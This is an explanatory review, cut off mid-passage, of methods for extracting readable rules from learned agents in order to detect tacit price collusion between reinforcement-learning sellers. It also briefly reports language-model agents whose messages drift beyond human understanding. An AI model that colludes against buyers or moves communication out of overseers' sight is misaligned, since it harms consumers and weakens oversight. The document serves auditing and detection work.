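# Rule-based models of interacting learned agents: detecting collusion and other joint behaviour

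## What is a rule-based model of a learned agent, and what counts as coordination?

A rule-based model of a learned agent is a short, readable description of how a piece of software behaves after training. The software might set prices, steer a robot or play a game. Its behaviour is usually stored in a large table of numbers or the weights of a neural network, which are hard to read, so researchers build a simpler model and check how closely it matches the original. This model may be a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action), a small automaton (a few modes with rules for switching between them) or a table of price responses.

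Modelling gets harder when several agents learn together, because what each one does depends on what the others do. A model of each agent on its own might miss a strategy that exists only when the agents interact. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from simulated markets in which two programs set prices. Researchers have studied robot teams, game players and agents built on language models much less.

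### Agents, policies and surrogates

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation, acts and observes the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government about language-model agents, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent and notes that chess engines and self-driving cars have it too. The state is the information the agent uses to choose its next action. The policy is the rule, learned or written, for making that choice.

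Suppose two coffee shops can each charge a high or a low price, and the software in each shop sets today's price using only yesterday's two prices. There are four possible states, so a policy is a table with four rows. The third column below gives the policy that the software in both shops has learned. The fourth gives a simple rule that imitates it, "charge what the rival charged yesterday".

| Own price yesterday | Rival's price yesterday | Learned policy | Imitation |
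|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | high |
| high | low | low | low |
| low | high | low | high |
| low | low | high | low |

The joint policy is both shops' policies taken together. Once the software stops learning and experimenting, each shop has a frozen policy, which an outsider can query row by row. The last column shows a surrogate, a simpler, readable model built to imitate a learned policy. Its fidelity is how often its action matches the agent's on a stated set of situations.

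Fidelity depends heavily on the set of situations over which it is measured. Two shops that start with high prices keep them high, so ordinary play visits only the first row. The surrogate's fidelity is 100 percent on that row but 50 percent over all four. A different surrogate, "charge high if yesterday's prices matched, otherwise low", is just as short and agrees with the learned policy on all four rows.

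The weaker surrogate also mispredicts how the two shops behave together. If one shop cuts its price for a day, the learned policies produce one day of low prices in both shops and then a return to high prices. Two shops that copy each other would instead keep swapping the high and low prices forever. The ordinary run of prices would not have revealed this difference.

There are two broad ways to build surrogates for a group of agents. Separate extraction builds each agent's surrogate individually and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Joint extraction builds the surrogates together, so that each accounts for the others.

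### Teamwork, collusion and accidents

Agents can coordinate for different reasons. In intended teamwork, a designer rewards the agents for a shared result, such as several robots carrying one load. The training is meant to produce coordination, and a readable model helps an engineer see which agent does what.

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Each program sets prices to increase its own firm's profit, and buyers pay more as a result. Many economists do not count high prices alone as collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, follow the economist Joseph Harrington in also requiring a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price high.

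Calvano and colleagues use the stricter test because of an earlier result. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that learning programs restricted output, which raises prices, and called this collusion. But the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, which would make them unable to punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these programs had failed to learn how to maximise their profits. High prices alone therefore don't show whether programs are colluding or optimising badly. The difference matters to regulators because firms would probably soon drop software that optimises badly.

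Some joint behaviour has no designer and no obvious beneficiary. Reid and colleagues describe failures that arise from interactions between agents and are beyond any single organisation's controls. Their examples include messages between agents that drift until people can no longer follow them, and populations of agents that acquire abilities no individual member has. Tacit collusion is also undesigned in most of the simulations, so it is not sharply distinct from these failures. The practical difference is that economic theory provides a benchmark for prices, while it is much less clear what "no coordination" would look like among many language-model agents. This is probably one reason detection research has concentrated on markets.

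### The standard pricing simulation

Most of that research uses the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, or a close variant. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Seller *i* sells the quantity

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and earns a profit of $(p_i - c)\,q_i$ in the round. Economists call this logit demand. Here *a* = 2 stands for the quality of the product, *c* = 1 is the cost of one unit, and $a_0$ = 0 sets the appeal of the outside option, which is to buy from neither seller. The parameter *μ* = 0.25 governs how different the two products seem to buyers; as it approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes.

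At the competitive price, about 1.473, no seller gains by changing its price in a single round. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximises the sellers' total profit. Calvano and colleagues let each seller choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, a range that extends a little beyond both of these prices. Each seller sees only the two prices of the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and a policy assigns one of the 15 prices to each state.

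The formula also shows how much a seller can gain in one round by undercutting the other. When both sellers charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.62 and the other doesn't, the one that cuts earns about 0.353 and the other about 0.237. A seller that considered only the current round would always undercut, so a lasting price of 1.775 needs an explanation.

The sellers learn by tabular Q-learning, an old and simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Each keeps a table with one score for every combination of state and price, 3,375 scores in all. A score estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that state. After each round the seller updates the one score it has just tested:

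$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\,[\,\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\,]$$

The new score is a weighted average of the old score and a new estimate, which is the profit *π* just earned plus the discounted best score available in the next state *s′*. In the main experiment, the weight on the new estimate, *α*, is 0.15, and the discount factor, *δ*, is 0.95, so a unit of profit one round later is worth 0.95 now. At first the sellers pick prices at random. The chance of a random pick shrinks steadily, and otherwise a seller charges the price with the highest score. In the main experiment, about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million.

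Neither seller has a model of the other, and each treats the rival's last price as part of the state. Under certain conditions, Q-learning is sure to find the best policy for a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. A rival that is also learning keeps changing those rules, so Calvano and colleagues had no guarantee that play would settle down. They stopped a session once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point, typically after between 400,000 and several million rounds. The preferred prices at the end are the frozen policies that later researchers have examined.

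### The collusion index

The collusion index shows how far an outcome lies between competition (0) and monopoly (1). Calvano and colleagues compute it from profits:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^{N}$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^{M}$ the profit at the monopoly price. Others put prices in place of profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in a replication of this market and found that they settled at a price of 1.775 on average. On the price version that gives

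$$\frac{1.775-1.473}{1.925-1.473} = \frac{0.302}{0.452} \approx 0.67$$

The same price scores about 0.87 on the profit version. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so sellers collect most of the gain from collusion well before they reach the monopoly price. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) gives another example, in which a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices scores 0.70 on profits. A paper that reports 0.67 and one that reports 0.85 may therefore be describing nearly the same market.

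The zero point of the profit score is also slightly imprecise, because the exact competitive price is not among the 15 prices sellers can choose. Sellers that settled on the nearest price above it would already score about 0.12, so small positive scores mean very little.

### What the simulations and the petrol stations showed

Earlier simulations of learning sellers had also produced high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that the 2020 paper became a landmark because it also offered a mechanism, in which the sellers seemed to have learned to punish a rival that undercut them. High prices appeared under a wide range of settings. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average profit index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. In the main experiment, with 1,000 sessions, it was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with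 four. In about 64 percent of sessions each seller ended on a constant price, and in the rest prices moved in a cycle, usually of two rounds.

Two comparisons suggest that bad learning alone did not cause the high prices. Sellers without any memory scored only slightly above the blurred zero, and the index fell to 0.16 when the discount factor dropped to 0.35. High prices appeared when sellers could react to the past and had a reason to care about the future, as the theory of collusion predicts. The researchers also forced one seller to cut its price for a single round (an impulse-response test) and interpreted the rival's reaction as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduce that reaction and do not dispute the high prices, but they do dispute that the reaction is punishment.

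Calvano and colleagues presented their simulation as a proof of concept, and its fixed demand and hundreds of thousands of practice rounds make it quite different from a real market. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as the number of price changes per day and the speed of response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such markers shifted within four weeks of each other, and about 20 percent of stations met this test. Stations may adopt the software for reasons that also affect their margins, so the study used adoption across a station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

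Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the accepted paper by two of its four authors, reports an average increase of roughly 15 percent, and almost 40 percent in small markets where every station adopted. An earlier working paper by Assad reported 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent for two-station markets where both adopted. The pattern was more consistent between versions than the size of the increases.

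That pattern matters here because it depends on the market as a whole, since margins did not change when one station adopted the software and its rivals did not. Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted it, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, while its response to price increases did not change. This is consistent with punishment or with price matching. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms. Nobody in the study could inspect the software, so what it would have done in other circumstances is unknown.

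### Why a price record is not enough

Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that a record of prices shows how a policy acted in the states that came up, but not how it would respond in other states. Suppose two simulated sellers have both charged 1.775 for a year. Their record covers one state out of 225. One seller's policy might be to charge 1.775 whatever happens, in which case its rival could undercut it every day at no risk. Or the policy might be to drop the price as soon as the rival undercuts it. Both policies would produce the same record, but only the second gives the rival a reason to keep its price up. Prices in real records vary more, but some of that variation comes from shifts in demand, which are hard to tell apart from strategy.

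Access to the software solves part of the problem. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before firms deploy them. They also argue that an algorithm's pricing rules, unlike those of human managers, are written in its code, but this is too optimistic for learned policies. The code of a Q-learning seller contains little of interest besides the update formula, and the pricing rule is in the 3,375 scores learned in training.

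Seeing all of those scores is not enough to explain an agent's strategy. Calvano and colleagues knew what each of their sellers would do in every possible state but still found the strategies hard to describe. The policies differed so much between sessions that averaging them produced an almost flat response, which did not show the pattern that had kept prices high in each session. They concluded that such strategies "may be better studied in pairs", with each policy examined alongside the one it had trained against.

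## How are readable rules extracted from a single learned agent?

A full list of an agent's choices is too hard to interpret, so an analyst needs a much shorter description that yields nearly the same choices. Researchers have built these descriptions, called surrogates, from decision trees, logical rules, automata and ranked arguments. Most of this work began with one agent in an environment with fixed rules, such as a video game, so the results below come mostly from games and control tasks rather than markets.

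### Copying an agent into a decision tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. They chose trees because software can prove facts about a tree far more easily than about a neural network. VIPER is old for the field, but researchers still compare newer methods with it.

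The obvious way to copy an agent is to record its play and fit a tree to the record. The trouble is that the tree makes small mistakes, and these lead to states that the agent never visited and the record doesn't cover. VIPER therefore lets the tree play and collects the agent's choices in the states that the tree reaches:

1. Run the current tree in the environment and record every state it reaches. No tree exists in the first round, so the original agent plays instead.
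2. Query the original agent for the action it would have chosen in each of those states.
3. Add these pairs of states and actions to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the data, picking states with a large weight more often.
5. Fit a new tree to this training set and return to the first step.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

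The weighted draw is VIPER's main addition to an earlier imitation method called DAgger. The weight of a state *s* is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *Q(s,a)* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its own policy afterwards. *V(s)* is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from *s* onwards. The weight is therefore how much expected reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action in that state.

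Suppose a delivery robot knows only two states, an open corridor and the top of a staircase, and can turn left or right.

| State | Visits | Robot's choice | Q(left) | Q(right) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | left | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Staircase | 10 | right | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The smallest possible tree has no branches, so it takes the same action in both states. Without the weights, the best fit is to turn left, because this matches the robot in 90 visits out of 100. But turning left is wrong in the ten visits to the staircase, and it loses 10 units of reward each time, or 100 in total.

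With the weights, the corridor counts for 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the staircase for 10 × 10 = 100, so about 92 percent of the new training set comes from the staircase. The tree now turns right. It disagrees with the robot in 90 visits out of 100, but those mistakes have a total weight of only 9. A tree with one question could match the robot in both states, so the weights matter most when a tree is too small to copy the robot in every state.

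In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions) to get a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took three nodes, one question and two possible actions. Controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes, and the tree still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

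Most of these trees are too big to read, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for this. A reader can trace the path through a deep tree that led to one action, but can't work through the whole tree in their head.

VIPER's weights are also poorly suited to detecting collusion, because they measure how much a mistake would reduce the agent's own return but not how it would change a rival's behaviour. A seller's response to a price cut might make little difference to its own profit and still be the reason its rival doesn't cut. VIPER would give that response little weight. The weights also don't help with states that never come up. If a tree always charges the usual price against a settled rival, play won't reach other states unless the analyst starts it from many different pairs of prices.

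### Mining rules for part of a policy

A decision tree has to choose an action in every state, even where the agent's behaviour is messy. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, which describes only part of the policy, using separate rules. A positive rule gives conditions under which the agent takes an action, and a negative rule gives conditions under which it avoids one. In Pac-Man, one negative rule was "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".

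To find the rules, the researchers ran each trained agent for 600 episodes and recorded its choices. They used LIME, a method that varies the inputs around a single decision, to estimate which features of the situation influenced it. A standard rule-learning program built rules from the recorded choices, favouring those features. For negative rules, it looked for features shared by the states in which a given action had the lowest Q-value. The researchers kept only rules that were at least 90 percent accurate and applied in at least 1 percent of situations.

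The 1 percent threshold keeps the list short, but it would be a poor choice for studying collusion. If two sellers rarely undercut each other, their responses to undercutting would also be rare, so a rule describing those responses could easily fall below the threshold.

LEGIBLE then checks whether the agent has learned each rule in general or only in the situations where the rule turned up. It uses metamorphic relations from software testing, which specify how a program's output should respond to a known change in its input. An image classifier that labels a photograph as a cat, for example, should give a rotated copy the same label. In Pac-Man the relation is a quarter turn, so rotating the rule about the north wall gives matching rules for the east, south and west walls. The researchers ran the agent again and forced it to obey the whole set. If its reward rose significantly, they concluded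 that it had not learned the other versions properly.

In six Pac-Man levels, 8 to 16 percent of LEGIBLE's rule sets exposed a weakness of this kind, compared with 0 to 4 percent of randomly generated rule sets. The results were less clear in five driving tasks, where the rates were 5 to 16 percent for LEGIBLE and 0 to 24 percent for random rules. Random rules had the higher rate in three of the five tasks. Tappler and colleagues used a significance threshold of 5 percent, so chance could account for some of the weaknesses, especially in the task where only 5 percent of LEGIBLE's rule sets exposed one.

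The combined rules improved the agents. On the full-sized Pac-Man level, the average reward rose from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while doubling the training time without the rules left it at 1,552.4. In one driving task, the reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8, compared with 74.3 after extra training. At an intersection, the reward rose only from 11.5 to 12.7.

Readers can easily overgeneralize from a surrogate's rules. The rule about the north wall does not show that the agent avoids walls in every direction. In two of the levels, enforcing rotated versions of a similar rule raised the reward, so the agent had not fully learned to avoid walls in all directions.

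### Automata and memory

Trees and mined rules have no memory, so they can use past prices only if those prices are among their inputs. In the standard pricing simulation, a tree that takes the previous round's two prices as inputs can represent a seller's policy exactly. This approach is not enough for agents that keep track of a longer history.

A simple example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies for this game. One of them, Fool Me Once, cooperates until its opponent has defected twice and then defects forever. A table based on the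 last five rounds can't represent this strategy because it leaves out earlier defections. An automaton can represent it with three modes: no defections so far, one defection, and two or more.

The automata in this research are usually Moore machines, in which each mode has one action and a rule determines the next mode from the current mode and the latest observation. A longer memory doesn't always raise the score. In the tournament, a lookup table based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves averaged 2.955 points a round, while an automaton with 16 modes averaged 2.952. Training left two of the 16 modes unused, so counting modes can overstate a strategy's complexity.

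Harper and colleagues trained their automata directly. Many learned agents with memory instead use a recurrent neural network, which carries a long list of numbers from one step to the next. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converts such a network into a Moore machine, partly because attempts to train good machines of this kind from scratch on Atari video games had failed. As *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) explains, the conversion adds a layer that reduces the list to units with the values −1, 0 or 1. Each combination of values that occurs can then serve as a mode. Further training on the original network's choices can recover some of the performance lost in the conversion.

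Another approach is to build the automaton by querying the network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. Their networks were not agents, but the same approach can work when the output is an action. They used a learning algorithm called L*, which feeds sequences to the network and records the outputs until it has enough to construct an automaton. To revise the automaton, L* then needs a counterexample, a sequence for which the automaton and the network give different outputs.

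No practical method can check every possible sequence, so Weiss and colleagues compared each proposed automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states. When the automaton and the map gave different results for a sequence, the researchers ran the network on it and corrected whichever was wrong. Every counterexample they found was therefore real, but they couldn't guarantee that they had found them all.

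The method worked very well on simple networks. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small test languages in under two seconds. For random languages that need ten modes, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 percent of random sequences, even sequences of 1,000 symbols. The method did much worse on a network trained to recognise email addresses. After 400 seconds, the best available automaton had 134 modes, and its accuracy on the training data was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

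### Ranking arguments that a person has written

*MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) starts with hand-written rules and uses the agent's play to work out how much weight each one has. It calls these rules arguments, each of the form "if this condition holds, this agent should take this action". The main test was a simulated football game in which three learned players, the takers, try to win the ball from four keepers that follow hand-written policies. Under one argument, a taker should tackle if it is the closest to the ball. Under others, it should mark a particular keeper who is far from all the takers or in an open position.

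For each decision in the log, MARLeME finds the arguments whose conditions held. Each argument that recommended the action the player took gains a point over each argument that recommended a different one. MARLeME then discards the smallest counts and ranks the arguments by the rest, using a default order supplied by the user where the counts don't determine the ranking. Two arguments conflict if they recommend different actions for one player or the same action for two players, in which case the higher-ranked argument wins.

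The rankings suggested a division of labour. Tackling the ball ranked first for all three takers. After that, the first taker concentrated on keepers 2 and 3, the second on keeper 3, and the third on keeper 4. The models of the three takers chose the same action as the learned players 86, 68 and 84 percent of the time. When the models replaced the learned players, the takers needed an average of 10.71 seconds to end an episode instead of 9.55, so they played somewhat worse. On a simpler task with one agent, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the model matched the agent's action 93 percent of the time. That task could be covered with 1,200 automatically generated arguments, one for each action in each cell of a grid of positions and speeds.

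A ranking can only show arguments that its author included in the list. If the second taker was responding to something else, MARLeME could not represent it, and Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that a larger set of arguments might raise the 68 percent. They also modelled each player separately, so although the list includes arguments about teammates, a reader has to compare the three rankings to see the division of labour.

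### Querying an agent and watching it play

Extraction methods differ in whether the analyst must be able to query the agent or only observe it. Querying lets the analyst choose a situation and see the agent's response. A regulator who has only a record of prices can't do this and has to wait for the situation to arise.

| Method | What it needs from the agent | Memory of past rounds |
|---|---|---|
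| VIPER | Its action in any state, and Q-values | Only what the state includes |
| LEGIBLE | Recorded play, further queries and Q-values | Only what the state includes |
| Automaton from queries | Its answer to any sequence, and its internal states | Yes, in the modes |
| Automaton fitted to a record | Recorded play | Yes, in the modes |
| MARLeME | Recorded play, plus arguments written by a person | Only what the conditions include |

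The difference is partly computational. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. L* finds the smallest automaton in time that grows only polynomially with the number of modes, provided it gets accurate answers to its queries, including whether a proposed automaton is correct.

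More seriously, a record can leave parts of a policy undetermined however long the analyst spends on it. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (Nay and Gilligan, 2016) measured this using simulated players with known strategies. Some played tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and others played grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected. Nay and Gilligan simulated about 17 million interactions and fitted two-mode automata to the records with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the candidates that predict best.

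Each automaton has ten entries, two for the actions and eight for the switches between modes. Four of the switches can never happen while a player follows its strategy exactly. For example, a player in the "cooperate" mode always cooperates, so its record can't show what it would do after defecting in that mode. Only the other six entries could be learned from a record. When neither player ever made a mistake, most of the fitted automata had at least two of the six wrong. Without mistakes, two tit-for-tat players that begin by cooperating produce the same record as two grim-trigger players, because both pairs cooperate forever.

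Mistakes revealed the players' strategies. When both players took the opposite of their intended action between 2.5 and 32.5 percent of the time, every fitted automaton was correct on all six entries. At higher error rates, the players' moves became too random for the method to recover the strategy. When only the opponent made mistakes, the fits stayed correct at those rates too.

Sellers that have settled on one price are like the players who never make mistakes, in that very little can be learned from their records. The four missing switches also matter, because they cover what a player does after a move that its own policy would not have chosen. An impulse-response test creates this situation, but a record of undisturbed play may contain no examples of it.

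Nay and Gilligan also fitted an automaton to real human play, using 108,305 decisions from laboratory experiments. The automaton amounts to the rule "cooperate only if both players cooperated in the last round", and it correctly predicted 82 percent of another 27,083 decisions. Tit for tat predicted 77 percent and grim trigger 72 percent. But because this is a single rule for hundreds of people, it describes typical behaviour, and we can learn little from it about any particular person.

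Querying an agent is useful only if the analyst asks about the right situations. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise strings with correctly balanced brackets, then compared their method of searching for counterexamples with random sampling. In 400 seconds each, their search found ten counterexamples and random sampling found two. The automaton produced using their search agreed with the network on 99.98 percent of its training data, compared with 87.12 percent for the one produced using random sampling. Their search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training examples.

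### Measuring fidelity

A surrogate can match an agent perfectly in the states that occur during play and be wrong elsewhere. Suppose two frozen sellers have each settled on a price of 1.775. The surrogate "always charge 1.775" matches a seller in every visited state and earns the same profit when it replaces one of them, but it might match in only one of all 225 states (0.4 percent).

Counting all states equally can mislead in the opposite direction. A surrogate that was wrong only in the state where both sellers charge 1.775 would score 99.6 percent yet predict the wrong price from the first round. Checking every state is also impractical for an agent whose inputs are camera images or dozens of continuous measurements.

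Researchers therefore often measure the reward that the surrogate earns when it acts in the agent's place. This can give a very different result from measuring agreement. Bastani and colleagues show this with a hypothetical corridor in which the best policy is to walk left and turn off at one particular point to collect a large reward. A policy of always going left matches the best policy at every step except the turning but earns nothing, while a policy of always going right disagrees at almost every step but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

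In practice, too, surrogates that agree more often with their agents do not always play better. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) compares surrogates for agents that play Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, one surrogate agreed with its agent 82.9 percent of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree scored higher than the original agent but agreed with it only 54.7 percent of the time, so the tree is a poor guide to how that agent plays.

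An extracted tree can score well on both agreement and reward and still make errors in rare states. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test runs. They then used a program to try to prove that the tree never loses. The program found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one node, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

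Fifty perfect runs are weak evidence against rare faults. If a fault affects one starting position in a hundred, 50 random runs have about a 60 percent chance of missing it ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). More runs would help catch faults that depend on the starting position, but not a faulty response that ordinary play never triggers. To test for one, the researcher has to put the agent into the rare state on purpose and report the agreement there separately.

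Some test runs contain almost no information about the policy. *ReShap* (2026) reports agreement for decision trees and two kinds of regression, but omits one of the regressions for some agents in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner because the recorded runs contained only one distinct action. A surrogate that always chose that action would have scored 100 percent on those runs.

### Newer methods

Recent work has improved on VIPER, but there is still a trade-off between accuracy and readability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a later tree-based method, MoËT, beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward. It also describes a kind of tree that gets closer to the original agent's performance as it gets deeper, but also gets harder to interpret. In the 2025 Atari comparison, decision trees were generally the best of the three kinds of surrogate, though a regression beat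 the tree for one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) accepts the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Like VIPER, it copies the agent most closely where the choice of action has large long-term effects, and it allows a simpler rule elsewhere. In a financial trading task, it produced a linear formula that matched the agent's most important decisions and revealed patterns that a standard feature-importance analysis had missed. Because it also ranks decisions by their value to the agent, it could overlook the same responses to a rival that VIPER could.

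Recent work on models with memory includes *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with agents that can observe only part of their situation. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER to several agents at once, building each agent's tree to take account of the others.

Few of these papers test whether people can use the models. *ReShap* includes a small test in which participants answered four questions about a decision tree, each with different input values. The test recorded their answers, how long they took and how far they trusted the model. A fidelity score can't replace such a test, because a surrogate can match its agent perfectly and still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

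## Do rules extracted separately still coordinate when put together?

An analyst with a surrogate for each agent can run the surrogates together to see whether they still coordinate. If each surrogate copies its agent exactly, and the agents choose their actions independently, the surrogates will behave together as the agents do. Readable surrogates are rarely exact, though, and small errors in each can greatly change what the group does. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing decision trees built for one agent at a time with trees built together. The trees built together usually coordinated better, but not in every task.

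### When separate copies lose nothing

Suppose each agent looks at its own observation and picks an action, with no other link between the agents' choices. The probability of any combination of actions is then the product of the individual probabilities:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_n(a_n \mid o_n)$$

Here *s* is the state, and $o_i$ and $a_i$ are what agent *i* observes and does. If one robot turns left 70 percent of the time in some state and another turns left 60 percent of the time, the product gives a 42 percent chance that both turn left. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) defines a joint policy as a product of this kind. If every factor on the right is exact, the joint policy on the left is exact too. The equation fails if the agents share a source of randomness, because their choices are then linked in a way their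 observations don't explain.

In the example of the two coffee shops, the exact rule, "charge high if yesterday's prices matched, otherwise low", doesn't mention cooperation, but two copies of it respond to a price cut just as the original software does. Rules extracted separately can therefore preserve a joint strategy, provided the analyst runs the finished rules together.

The copies must be exact in every state, including states the agents never reach. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the original agents visit every state, any copy that produces the same frequencies of states and actions is identical to them. If the agents never visit some states, a copy can match everything they did and still react differently when one agent changes its behaviour.

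In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. Research on copying such agents shows that a copy can match them perfectly in every state they visit and still be very far from an equilibrium, so that one player could gain a great deal by switching to another policy. This problem could easily arise in the standard pricing simulation, where two sellers that have settled on a price of 1.775 visit only one of their 225 states.

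### How small errors add up

Suppose two surrogates each match their own agent on 95 percent of steps, and their errors are independent. Both match on 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of steps. The chance that both match throughout a 20-step run is only about 13 percent ($0.9025^{20} \approx 0.13$). With three agents it falls to about 5 percent. For two surrogates to match throughout 90 percent of such runs, each would need to match its agent on about 99.7 percent of steps.

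The 90 percent figure assumes that the two surrogates make errors independently, a simplification with a modest effect. The pair would match on 95 percent of steps if their errors always fell on the same steps, and on 90 percent if they never did. Assuming that errors are independent from step to step matters more, because a surrogate that is wrong in only one rare state could match most runs perfectly and fail in the few that pass through it. As with a single tree, the first wrong action may also lead to states where nobody has checked the surrogates.

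Whether a surrogate's error does harm can depend on the other agent. Suppose two robots pass safely in a corridor because each steps to its own right. If both surrogates step left instead, they also pass safely, although neither matches its robot. If only one steps left, they collide, even though the other is a perfect copy. Separate fidelity scores can't show whether the surrogates will collide, because that depends on how their errors combine.

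Bergerault and colleagues give a general limit on how much reward such errors can cost:

$$\text{lost reward} \le \frac{n\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The number of agents is *n*, and *γ* is the discount factor. The error *ε* is the average difference between the worst surrogate's action probabilities and its agent's, over the states the original agents visit. If each agent always chooses the same action in a given state, each disagreement counts as 2, so 95 percent fidelity gives *ε* = 0.1.

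With two agents and a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 2 × 0.1 / 0.0025 = 80. If the reward in each step lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 40, so the limit is too high to guarantee anything. To guarantee a loss of at most 4, a tenth of the maximum, each surrogate would need a fidelity of 99.75 percent. Actual losses may be much smaller than this worst case, but the usual fidelity scores of readable surrogates are far too low for such a guarantee.

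### Building trees separately or together

The *MAVIPER* paper of 2022 introduced an algorithm for each approach. Both extend VIPER to several agents.

IVIPER builds each agent's tree separately, with the original networks controlling all the other agents. For each agent, it keeps the tree that performed best alongside those networks. The trees therefore never play with one another during this process.

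MAVIPER follows the same rounds as VIPER but builds the trees together. All the current trees play at once to produce the training data. MAVIPER then takes the agents in turn, adding one level of questions to each agent's tree, and repeats this until all the trees reach the maximum depth. After the last round, it keeps the set of trees that performed best as a group.

Before adding a question to a tree, MAVIPER predicts what each agent's finished tree would do at every point in the training data. It drops a point if too few of these predictions match the original agents' actions, because one agent's correct action may be of little use if its teammates act wrongly. In the experiments, it allowed at most one wrong prediction per point.

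The two algorithms also weight states differently. IVIPER gives state *x* the weight

$$w_i(x) = V_i(x) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, \pi_{-i}(x))$$

As in VIPER, this is how much agent *i* would lose by taking its worst action, but here the other agents keep their original actions, $\pi_{-i}(x)$. The expected reward $Q_i$ now depends on every agent's actions.

MAVIPER takes an average over the other agents' possible actions $a_{-i}$:

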